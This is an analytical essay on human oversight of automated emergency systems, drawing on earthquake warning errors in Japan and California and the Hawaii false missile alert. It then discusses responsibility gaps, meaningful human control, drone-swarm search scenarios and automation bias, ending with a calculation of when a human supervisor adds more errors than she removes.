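An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave ahead of the slower one that does more damage. Early warning systems detect the fast wave, estimate the earthquake's location and size, and send an alert while the slower wave is still travelling. These systems are older automation with a narrow task, not AI agents that plan their own steps, but they take consequential action with no human in the loop and have a public record of successes and failures.

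In Japan, computers calculate and issue earthquake warnings without human approval. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026), a monthly record of these warnings, lists five public warnings in April 2026, issued 7.5 to 19.8 seconds after the system detected the earthquake. The agency reports that the only one in August took 3.3 seconds. These times are too short for a person to read a seismogram and approve an alert.

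Acting at machine speed can bring a large benefit. In the March 2011 earthquake, a coastal sensor picked up the tremor 12 to 15 seconds before the Sendai area began to shake strongly enough to halt the bullet trains. JR East (2011), which runs the line, reports that the detection cut the power and applied the emergency brakes on all the affected trains, and that no bullet train in service derailed. A controller who needed ten seconds to think would have used up most of the warning. But automatic braking isn't always enough. In the March 2022 earthquake, 16 of a bullet train's 17 cars derailed on the same line, and The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt* reports that this happened just before or after the train stopped.

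In 2023, Metrolink in California connected trains across its network to ShakeAlert, the US earthquake early warning system. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in April 2025 automatically halted three Metrolink trains.

These systems also raise false alarms. On 4 December 2025, phones across northern and eastern California warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The US Geological Survey's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five stations. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications, one had a malfunctioning seismometer, and one picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient". People on watch checked the data after the alert had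 gone out and took the earthquake off the website, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). They were close to being on the loop, but they could not stop the alert from going out.

In *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), a project scientist says the false alarm was ShakeAlert's first alert for an earthquake that had not occurred, compared with 170 for real ones. That is a good record, although the 170 include some bad estimates. In 2021, for example, the system reported a magnitude 6 earthquake near Lake Tahoe that was actually a 4.7.

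Japan has had more disruptive errors. In 2020 its earthquake warning system placed a magnitude 5.8 earthquake about 450 kilometres from its true position and so overestimated its size. The warning went to Tokyo and 14 other prefectures, home to about half the country's population, and stopped trains and subways in the capital for hours, according to Bloomberg's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge* (2020). An official at the weather agency said such incidents reduce trust in the system.

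Automatic braking still seems the right choice. Because a stopped train can start again and a derailment may kill people, an operator can accept quite a few false stops for each derailment avoided. This reasoning is weaker for public alerts. People may fall while rushing for cover, and several false alarms may reduce their trust, which cancelling an alert cannot restore, and lead them to ignore the next real one.

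### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, residents of Hawaii received a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. No AI was involved, and a person chose the message and confirmed it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary account of the Federal Communications Commission's investigators to the commission, which regulates US telecommunications.

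The state's emergency management agency was running an unannounced drill at a change of shift. At 8:05 a supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the military command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack. Three officers heard the call. The one at the alert terminal later reported hearing only that the attack was real. At 8:07 that officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes when the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same prompt it displayed before a test.

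At 8:08 the officer's own phone sounded the alert. By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that it was false. The agency had taken about two minutes to notice and understand its error, but it took much longer to correct it. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which instructed equipment to stop repeating it but couldn't remove it from phones or send an all-clear. They rang the counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. They posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but the governor didn't know his Twitter password and couldn't share it until 8:24.

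Staff met at 8:27 to discuss sending a second message over the alerting system itself. They phoned federal officials at 8:30 to ask which message code to use, and once they got through, everyone agreed within 45 seconds. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

The chance to stop the alert ended with the click, or within a minute of it. The agency spent the other 37 minutes trying to limit the alert's effects, and most of that time working out how. Wiley reports that the agency had never considered that it might send a false alert and had no procedure for correcting one. The agency has since prepared a correction template and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. The investigators' final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, also concluded that the officer believed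 the threat was real.

The case suggests that human approval is not a safeguard in itself. The officer had authority, saw a confirmation prompt and was not competing with a machine, but misunderstood the situation. A second officer would probably have caught the error, since the others in the room had realised that it was a drill. The prompt required another click but gave the officer no new information, and an agent's request for approval could easily do the same.

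### Whether emergencies now demand machine speed

Some writers see these cases as a reason for more automation. In *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies*, Scotti di Uccio claims that disasters are "already escalating at machine speed". He argues that responders still depend on human reaction times, but now often have only minutes or even seconds to detect, analyse, decide and act. His examples are wildfires and flash floods that worsen within minutes, cyberattacks that disable several hospitals or utilities at once, and failures that spread from power to water to transport.

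He heads a Belgian security and defence engineering firm, so he may have a commercial interest in this view, and he offers no measurements of how decision windows have changed. His examples also differ greatly in speed. By his own account, linked infrastructure can fail "within hours", which leaves time to call people in and consult them. Earthquakes do require an automatic response, but they always have, and the change is that sensors and computers can now use the few seconds available.

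More usefully, he locates most of the delay in observing the event and making sense of the data. He wants AI to shorten those steps while emergency managers stay on the loop, with authority over every decision that affects public safety. Suppose a manager has 30 minutes to order an evacuation and spends 20 of them reconciling maps and reports. If software did that in one minute, she would have 29 minutes to decide and act. This would increase human control, provided she could check the software's account of the event. He wants the system to give reasons with each recommendation, such as the tidal surge, blocked escape routes and wind forecasts that make it necessary to evacuate a zone. She would need time to read those reasons, but probably much less than she would need to gather them herself.

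Problems start when the software gets faster and the manager has more tasks. If she can assess one zone in a tenth of the time, someone may well ask her to approve ten zones.

### Whether human control is an illusion

The most pessimistic argument comes from Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, who contend in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human control over AI systems in high-intensity warfare will be at best an illusion. Their title refers to a scene from the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got past them, concludes that all is well and orders the belt to go faster.

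They argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and more complicated networks will produce more decisions and leave less time for each. Officers who can't slow the pace will become a bottleneck, and every delay will make the next recommendation more out of date. Few will give up, because military culture discourages it, and help will be scarce when everyone needs it. In their view, officers will therefore improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that it prompts them less often. All three clear the backlog, but they leave the machine making decisions that officially belong to a person.

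The queueing example shows why this would be hard to detect. The reviewer in that example receives 60 recommendations an hour and has a workload of 1.5. If she approves them in bundles of three and spends 90 seconds on each bundle, her workload falls to 0.5. If she spends 20 seconds on each recommendation, it falls to 0.33, and if she lets the agent handle half of them alone, it falls to 0.75. Each change appears to restore control. The workload condition is therefore meaningful only if s is the time a proper review needs, and an agency can't learn that from logs of how long people actually spend.

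Hill and Gerras quote an intelligence officer who reportedly used Lavender, an Israeli system for choosing bombing targets in Gaza. The officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also about military and cyber operations, cites the same reports and argues that a reviewer who redoes the AI's work leaves little reason to use the AI, while one who doesn't adds little herself. Review that has become a formality slows the system without making it safer.

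The dilemma is too simple, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A telecommunicator can see at a glance that an agent has confused two streets with similar names, even if she couldn't have transcribed the call as quickly. The Cipher Brief itself accepts that reviewers catch obvious errors and that this is valuable. But some answers are nearly as hard to check as to produce. A manager who receives a flood forecast built from thousands of sensor readings can do little more than ask whether it looks odd.

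Reviewers may lack expertise as well as time. The Cipher Brief piece also describes a Microsoft programme, reported by ProPublica in 2025, in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems while American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them, often without understanding them. An agency could satisfy both the window and the workload conditions and still have reviewers who don't understand what they approve.

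The argument may apply less well to civil emergencies. Hill and Gerras concede that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings, and their case relies on an enemy who sets the pace. A wildfire also sets a pace, but it doesn't speed up when the fire service adopts better software. Much of a civil reviewer's load comes from her own agency's agents, and the agency can raise the threshold at which they alert her, add a reviewer or switch off an agent. But a thinly staffed office might not do any of this during a hurricane. It might well behave like the women at the conveyor belt, and the evidence from Lavender, a few reported testimonies from a war, can't establish how often that would happen.

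### Control through rules made beforehand

People can also exercise control before the event, through rules that authorise action in advance. For example, engineers and managers decided that Bay Area trains should slow to 27 miles an hour when the estimated shaking passes level IV on a standard intensity scale, so nobody has to decide in the moment. They had time to argue about the threshold, and they can change it. On this view, Hill and Gerras have shown only that one way of controlling a machine stops working at high speed. The arrangement may even count as meaningful human control, which depends on whether a system responds to the relevant human reasons rather than on whether someone presses a button.

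This reply works for earthquakes and trains, but it assumes that the people who wrote the rules foresaw what would happen and that the rules are still in force.

On 16 October 2026, at 12:40 pm, Japan's earthquake warning system warned of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any on record, and predicted shaking in the most violent category from Hokkaido to central Japan. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and the strongest shaking in Japan was barely perceptible. The weather agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes. Fourteen trams in Sapporo stopped for several minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*. Part of a bullet train line also halted, although its operator said the warning was not the direct cause.

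The agency later found two programming errors. The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues* explains that the program calculated the magnitude for a location far outside the area it covers, then applied it to a location inside the area when predicting the shaking. A safeguard should have prevented the inflated magnitude. After the 2020 false alert, the agency had set the system to ignore stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated location. Jiji Press's *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* reports that this setting was lost in a 2022 system update. In October 2026 the system used data from about 1,800 kilometres away, and a day after the alert the agency still didn't know how long the safeguard had been off, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵*.

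People had foreseen this kind of error and written a rule to prevent it, but for four years they wrongly believed the rule was protecting them. A hint of trouble with distent earthquakes came in June 2026, when the system mistook shaking from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines for a local earthquake in northern Japan and issued a lower-level alert. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026), a notice to users of its data, acknowledges the mistake. Replaying the 2020 earthquake through the software after each update would probably have exposed the missing setting. Control through rules requires this kind of maintenance, and someone must be responsible for doing it.

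ShakeAlert's false alarm is closer to an event that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Its designers had planned for bad signals, but evidently not for that combination from five stations at once. They can now write a rule for it, but the rule must not slow the system down or make it miss real earthquakes. Warning systems already miss some. On 1 August 2026, shaking in Kumamoto reached a level that normally calls for a public warning, but Japan's system had predicted one level lower and sent none, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's record.

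Adding a rule that the software must pass anything unfamiliar to a person works only if the software can detect that a case is unfamiliar. The October 2026 earthquake lay outside the area the software was built for, but the software treated it as though it lay inside.

People sometimes notice what a rule would have missed. At the Abu Dhabi panel, speakers described operators who delayed shooting down an incoming threat because there were civilians underneath. A designer who heard the story could write that exception into the software, but the operators had to recognise it the first time. They could do so only because they still had some time left to decide.

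When there is no time for a person to intervene, the damage from an unforeseen event depends largely on what the automatic action does when it is wrong. False alerts in Japan and California frightened people and stopped trains, but authorities could correct them within minutes or hours. An agent authorized in advance to evacuate a hospital would be more dangerous, even with an equally good record, because moving intensive care patients can kill some of them before anyone discovers that the flood forecast was wrong.

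## Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Suppose an agent orders a hospital evacuated because of a wrong flood forecast, and a patient dies in the ambulance. The engineers had tested the software carefully, the managers had chosen a sensible threshold, and nobody had time to review the order. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm that nobody could fairly be blamed for, called on to explain, or expected to have prevented.

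Scholars disagree about how common responsibility gaps are and how much they matter. Meaningful human control is an influential proposal for avoiding these gaps, and it depends little on whether a person approves each action.

### Matthias's argument, step by step

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the problem for machines that learn. His argument has six steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have more than one course of action open to her.
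2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator this control by describing how the machine will behave. An operator who uses it as described answers for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on. Neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
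4. A human supervisor often can't make up for this, because the machine has information she lacks, works too fast for her, or would cost too much to supervise.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concludes that people must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law, or they will unjustly blame one another for things they could not control.

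Matthias's main example is a vehicle on Mars. A technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle learns from its own camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and drives itself into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Blameless accidents already happen, as the first case shows, but Matthias worries that learning machines will make them common.

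Step 4 resembles the dilemma about review in the Cipher Brief piece. Matthias considers software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist. If a specialist could check every result, nobody would need the software.

Step 3 looks weaker today, at least for dispatch centres. A phone agent usually runs on a model that the vendor trained beforehand and changes only in updates, so it does not rewrite its own rules during a call. But people may be unable to predict a system because it is opaque or has many parts, so the gap can appear without any learning.

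### Four gaps in one rescue

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. In a flooded town, for example, an agent might assign rescue boats to streets, and a man might drown in Mill Lane while the nearest boat searches empty houses elsewhere.

If nobody deserves blame for the death, there is a culpability gap, which is the kind Matthias had in mind. The mapping company had correctly reported a closed bridge, the vendor had tested the agent's routing, and the dispatcher had followed procedure, but the combination sent the boat the wrong way. None of the three could have foreseen that result, so each has a good excuse. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, and large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI.

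A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own actions to one another. For example, if a man drowns in a flood, his daughter might ask the skipper of a rescue boat why she went to another street first. The daughter may not want to blame anyone, but the skipper can only answer that the other street was at the top of the screen.

The public accountability gap concerns what officials owe citizens. The county council holds a hearing and asks why the agent put Mill Lane last. The emergency manager doesn't know, and the vendor treats the weighting as a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that automation moves discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies that voters can't question.

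Active responsibility is a duty to prevent harm. Before the flood, somebody should have checked how the agent handles closed bridges. The vendor's product manager thought this was the customer's job. The county's training officer knew it was hers but had neither the time nor the skills. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count both failures as part of the active responsibility gap, because the manager did not recognise the duty and the officer could not fulfil it.

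An agency can close one gap and leave the others open. A compensation fund could pay the daughter without anyone finding out why the boat went elsewhere. Software that gave reasons for its rankings would help the skipper but would not give the training officer more time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against both shortcuts. They also think an agency can sometimes use software that doesn't give reasons, provided someone knows the system's limits and takes the duty to prevent harm seriously.

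### What the sceptics say

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that whoever deploys a machine always answers for what it does. A fire chief who releases a search swarm, knowing that nobody can predict exactly how it will behave, has chosen to take that risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this argument when the deployer has enough knowledge and training. Their example is a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, and who can fairly be blamed if it crashes.

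A deployer's responsibility depends largely on what it knew. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without a warning, but distinguishes this from responsibility for the particular journey that went wrong. That distinction disappears when the deployer was warned about the very harm that occurred. If the fire chief knew that the swarm misses people under concrete and sent nobody to look there, she can fairly be blamed for a survivor it missed. If the swarm failed in a way that no test had revealed, she is responsible only for choosing to use it, which may have been a good choice. An emergency office with one employee and only a sales brochure to go on may not have known enough to be blamed for either the choice or the harm.

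Simpson and Müller (2016), as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, agree that no one is to blame for some harms caused by AI but deny that this is a moral problem. They argue that society accepts occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions, and that it can accept similar failures from AI if the technology lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as engineers can manage.

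Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes people already know what reasonable care means. People know roughly what it means for a bridge, but they still disagree about what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on several companies and its users. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to leaving the safety threshold to engineers. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice, partly because those opinions may reflect the profession's own interests.

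John Danaher, another philosopher, argues that some responsibility gaps are tolerable and may even be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A medic with one helicopter and two dying patients faces such a choice, and a machine that chose for her could spare her a terrible burden.

This relief may not come, however. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on people working with drone swarms in disasters, reviews research indicating that remote drone operators can feel deep remorse even when they broke no rule and had no formal responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also cite a warning from Danaher's own earlier work that other people's desire for a scapegoat may grow when nobody is a fair target for blame.

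The sceptics are most persuasive about culpability. A council can accept that nobody deserved blame for the death in Mill Lane, but it should not accept that nobody can explain why the boat went elsewhere, or that nobody had the job of finding out beforehand what the agent would do.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners endorsed it before anyone had explained it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a definition with two conditions, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that she accepts as her own.

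Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One way to test this is to change a reason or fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes. For example, if the commander learns that a block is empty, crews should stop going there. The "system" includes the staff and their procedures as well as the software, so a person can supply a response that the software can't.

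The tracing condition requires that people can link whatever the system does to at least one human who designed or operates it. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's fuller version, this person must know what the system can and can't do, recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role.

A system can fail both the tracking and tracing conditions even when a person approves every action. Suppose the heatwave agent that proposes one welfare check a minute ranks residents only by age. The agency wants to reach whoever is most at risk, including younger people whose medication makes heat dangerous. The telecommunicator approves everything because she has no time to do otherwise, so nothing she knows about the residents affects the list, and the system doesn't track the agency's reasons. It also fails tracing if she doesn't know that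 age is the only factor, her manager never asked about the ranking, and the vendor's engineers don't know that the county has no other plan for finding people.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give general reasons why being in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a more important part. She may lack information or options, or misjudge what the system can do. She may also be psychologically unable to respond well under the circumstances.

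A fast system with nobody in the loop might still meet both conditions. The automatic braking on Bay Area trains responds to a relevant fact, the estimated shaking, and to a relevant reason, the managers' aim of preventing derailments. Tracing is satisfied if at least one engineer or manager knows how the sensors can fail and accepts that they would be accountable for a badly chosen threshold. The operator very likely employs such a person, but an outsider would have to ask to confirm it.

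Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think an unsupervised self-driving car could be under meaningful human control if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt this is possible for machines on present-day battlefields, where the morally relevant features are too hard for them to interpret, or for systems that reprogram themselves in ways nobody can check. Conditions on a street of collapsed houses seem closer to those on a battlefield than to those in a dedicated lane.

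This kind of control can also disappear without anyone noticing. While Japan's earthquake warning system ran without its safeguard, the weather agency's staff were wrong about the system's limits, which tracing requires them to know.

The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant. If the fire service wants a swarm to look for survivors and the police want it to look for looters, it can't fully serve both. A swarm that searched the mayor's street first on the mayor's orders would respond to somebody's reasons, but probably not to good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify moral reasons, which presumably excludes the mayor's, but someone still has to decide, preferably before a disaster, what counts as a moral reason for searching one street before another.

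### What the person watching needs

An engineer in another city can satisfy the tracing condition, so the two conditions don't guarantee that the person at the screen can do anything useful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold that this person's oversight is effective if and only if she has four things.

Causal power is a person's ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including the state of the system, how she could intervene and what each intervention would lead to. Self-control means that she can act on her own judgement and keep her attention on the task. Fitting intentions are aims that suit her role, above all a willingness to make the effort needed to reduce the risk.

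The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert had causal power and apparently meant well, but lacked epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that self-control is often a precondition for the power to act and the knowledge to act well. For example, a person having a seizure has neither. They also allow the required level to vary with context. Someone supervising an agent that answers questions about permits needs to know much less about it than someone supervising one that ranks casualties.

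Fitting intentions are the hardest to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but suggests that a satisfying job might make good intentions more likely. That suggestion is plausible for dispatch centres, where burnout is a common complaint.

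An overseer may also notice when she has no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Still, it suggests that an agency can't make people feel responsible just by appointing them to watch. People who doubt that they can affect the outcome may well stop trying.

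### A survivor the swarm cannot see

The conditions work together in this imagined search. On a cold night, an earthquake brings down part of a housing estate. Twelve drones with thermal cameras fly over it, and their software lists the people they find, with the strongest heat signature first. An operator approves the list in batches, and the incident commander sends crews to each location in turn. The drones find nine people but miss a woman who is alive under a concrete stairwell that hides her from the cameras. By dawn the crews have reached all nine. The commander marks the estate as searched, and the woman dies around noon.

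Now suppose responders on another estate use the same drones differently. The map shades every place the cameras can't see, and a ground team with dogs searches those places, starting where neighbours say someone is missing. The software uses heat readings only to find people, and a medic decides the order of rescue. A search manager who has trained with the swarm wrote these rules and is accountable for them.

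| Condition | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | Fails, because an unseen area looks the same as an empty one | Met, because the team treats unseen areas as still unsearched |
| Tracking the reasons | Fails, because heat shows who is easy to detect, and the commander wants to reach the most urgent cases first | Met, if the medic has enough information to judge urgency |
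| Tracing | Fails, because the engineer knows what the cameras miss and the commander knows how crews use the list, but nobody knows both | Met by the search manager |
| Causal power | Slight, because the operator can reject a location but not add one | The operator can add locations and redirect the ground team |
| Epistemic access | Fails, because the operator sees nine names for nine heat signatures and no sign of a tenth person | Better, although the operator still can't see under the concrete |
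| Self-control | Doubtful after hours of approving batches | Better, if the operator gets breaks and has fewer approvals to make |
| Fitting intentions | Probably met, unless managers judge the operator by how fast the list gets shorter | Met, if managers also ask how much of the estate remains unsearched |

Ranking people by heat would be a problem even if the cameras had found everyone. A man who is soaked and badly chilled may give off less visible heat than one waving from a roof, although he is much closer to death. Crews who follow the ranking could therefore reach him last.

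All four responsibility gaps could open after the first search. The commander can tell the woman's family that the cameras missed her, but can't explain why the team treated a missed area as an empty one. An inquiry would find a log of approvals with no record of what the operator could see. Before the earthquake, nobody had the job of comparing the cameras' blind spots with the search plan. Culpability is less clear. It is well known that thermal cameras can't see through concrete, so the agency would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the death. The death looks more like the result of people failing to ask an obvious question than of the unpredictable machine behaviour that Matthias described.

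Even with meaningful human control, the woman might die in the second search too if the dogs reach the stairwell an hour late. Tracking and tracing make it more likely that a response serves its purpose and that someone can answer for it, but they don't guarantee that everyone will be found alive.

Besides being unable to see through concrete, sensors can give inaccurate or unusable readings. Longo cites a 2023 study that estimated heart rates from drone footage, with an overall error of 14.3 beats a minute and no usable result in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the readings. Most research in this area relies on prototypes, healthy volunteers and simulated injuries, so performance at a real disaster could be worse. Longo therefore wants evaluators to count missed people, unusable readings and reversed priorities as well as report average accuracy.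 One design he describes, the Aerial Remote Triage System, makes some of the uncertainty explicit with a separate violet category for people who may be dead. Its designers hold that nobody can ethically declare a death from a drone.

### Longo's three levels

Anthony Longo of Tilburg University wrote his November 2026 report for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project developing drone swarms for soldiers and emergency responders. He argues that an agency can't fix the problems in a case like the first search by improving only one part of it. He distinguishes three levels. The interface is where operators and drones work together, through maps, alerts and controls. The infrastructure is the organisation around them, including its roles, training, procedures and logs. The imaginary is law, policy and the assumptions people share about what a disaster is and what it justifies.

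Four "translations" connect the levels, and the first search could go through all of them:

- **Habits harden.** What operators do at the interface settles into the organisation's procedures. Crews get used to working down the heat list, and a year later the manual instructs them to.
- **Routines become stories.** Established procedures shape what the public and policymakers think a disaster is. Officials report that the swarm found everyone it could detect, and people gradually assume that anyone it didn't detect was not there.
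- **Principles become procedures.** Organisations turn general principles into checklists and audit trails. A legal requirement for human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act, becomes a rule that an operator must sign off each list.
- **Procedures become prompts.** The rule reaches the operator as a box to click, and she remains formally responsible while losing the practical means to object.

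Longo's central claim is that people lose control mostly at the "joints" where the levels meet. Each fix for the first search would fail alone. Shading the unseen areas on the map would do little if the log still recorded only approvals, and a better log would do little if the public, and the politicians who fund the service, equated detection with need. He recommends changing all three together, so that the interface shows uncertainty, the procedures record the reasons people had at the time, and public reports state what the system could not see.

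This is useful advice for anyone buying a swarm, because vendors mostly sell improvements to the interface. But Longo based his claim on a selective review of the literature and two worked examples. He did not follow any agency over the years it would take for habits to become fixed, so the translations are hypotheses about how organisations change. The claim is also hard to refute, since nearly every failure in a disaster involves both software and organisation. Some failures can be explained without it. A routine test would probably have caught Japan's missing safeguard, whatever the public believed about disasters.

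### Responding to reasons instead of staying in control

Longo also wants to change what people expect of the operator. He thinks leading accounts of responsibility, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, assume that the operator can always intervene deliberately and with a full picture of the situation. No one supervising a dozen drones can do that. He proposes "response-ability" instead, the capacity to stay perceptive and morally alert to what is happening.

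He draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral life to taking part in traffic. A competent driver doesn't deliberate over every turn of the wheel, but she is still responsible because she can generally recognise and respond to reasons, such as a child near the kerb, and because other people praise, blame and correct her over time. An operator would be responsible in the same way if she could generally recognise and respond to the reasons that matter in her role, and learn from fair feedback.

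For this, she needs an interface that shows evidence against the system's conclusion and makes her current role clear. The organisation needs logs that record what she could have known. It also needs after-action reviews, the structured examinations that follow a response, to distinguish between operators who were overloaded, those who knowingly broke a rule, and those who reasonably disagreed with it.

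Longo partly attacks a position that nobody holds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their account so that a system could act without constant intervention, and Longo himself says in his summary of meaningful human control that no human has to direct every drone. In their account, tracking already means responding to reasons. Longo's contribution is mostly about the operator's ability to respond to reasons and how she keeps it over the years.

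The proposal does lower the standard for individual decisions. An operator may be good at recognising reasons in general but have had no chance to recognise the one that mattered on the night of the earthquake. Sterz and colleagues would call her oversight ineffective in that case, whatever her record. The comparison with traffic supports them, because a driver with twenty years of careful driving still needs working brakes. Feedback over time is also less useful when large disasters are rare. A phone agent's supervisor can learn from thousands of calls, but an operator might supervise a swarm at only one real earthquake in her career.

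The agency now faces a higher standard. It must give the operator evidence, time, practice and a fair review, and can no longer meet its duty just by seating her in front of an "approve" button. A busy agency might find it convenient to stop expecting operators to control the system, yet still not give them what they need to respond to reasons.

The risk is greatest where mistakes are irreversible. If a drone swarm is mapping flooded roads, general competence and a good review afterwards are probably enough, since a second flight can correct the map. Before an agent evacuates a hospital or a commander ends a search, someone should have the knowledge and the power to stop that particular decision. If there is no time for someone to step in, someone must have tested the rule behind the decision and be ready to answer for the result.

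## When responders trust an AI system too much or too little

A person who can stop an agent still has to judge when to do so. She can accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one, and precautions against one mistake often make the other more common.

### Four terms and how to measure them

Suppose software recommends which of two waiting patients should get the next ambulance. A dispatcher shows appropriate reliance if she follows the software when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Her rate of agreement doesn't show whether she does this. If the software is right 95% of the time and she accepts 95% of its recommendations, she may have rejected only the incorrect ones, or she may have rejected 5% at random and missed nearly every error. Researchers have to find out afterwards which patient was sicker, and can then calculate the share of correct recommendations she followed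 and the share of incorrect ones she rejected.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong patient on the software's advice, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a patient in danger because no alarm sounded. Counting how often people accept wrong recommendations would overstate the bias, since they would have made some of the same errors without the advice. A better measure compares people who receive wrong advice with people who handle the same cases without advice.

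Disuse means ignoring or rejecting help that would have improved the result. Researchers can measure it as the share of correct recommendations that people override, or as the accuracy they would have gained by following all of them.

The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who mostly watch while software does the work. They lose track of the situation and, over months, some of their skill, so they notice a failure late and take over badly. This happened to the aircrew who regained control of an iced-up plane only when the automation had reached its limit. Researchers can test for the problem by pausing a simulation and asking people what is happening. They can also make the automation fail without warning, then compare how quickly and well people take over with the performance of people who did the task by hand throughout.

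### A supervisor who adds errors

Adding a human supervisor can make results worse. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A supervisor reviews them all and corrects 30% of the errors, but she overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations. She removes 15 errors and adds 38, which raises the total from 50 to 73.

She isn't especially careless, since she leaves 96% of the correct recommendations alone. But the correct recommendations outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she helps only if her chance of catching an error is more than 19 times her chance of overturning a correct recommendation. More generally, she reduces the number of errors only if

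c × e > f × (1 − e),

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct recommendations she overturns.

| Situation | Errors without her | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| She overturns only 1% of correct recommendations | 50 | 15 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| She corrects 80% of the errors | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
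| The AI makes 200 errors | 200 | 60 | 32 | 172 |
| She reviews only 100 doubtful recommendations, 30 of them wrong | 50 | 9 | 2.8 | 43.8 |

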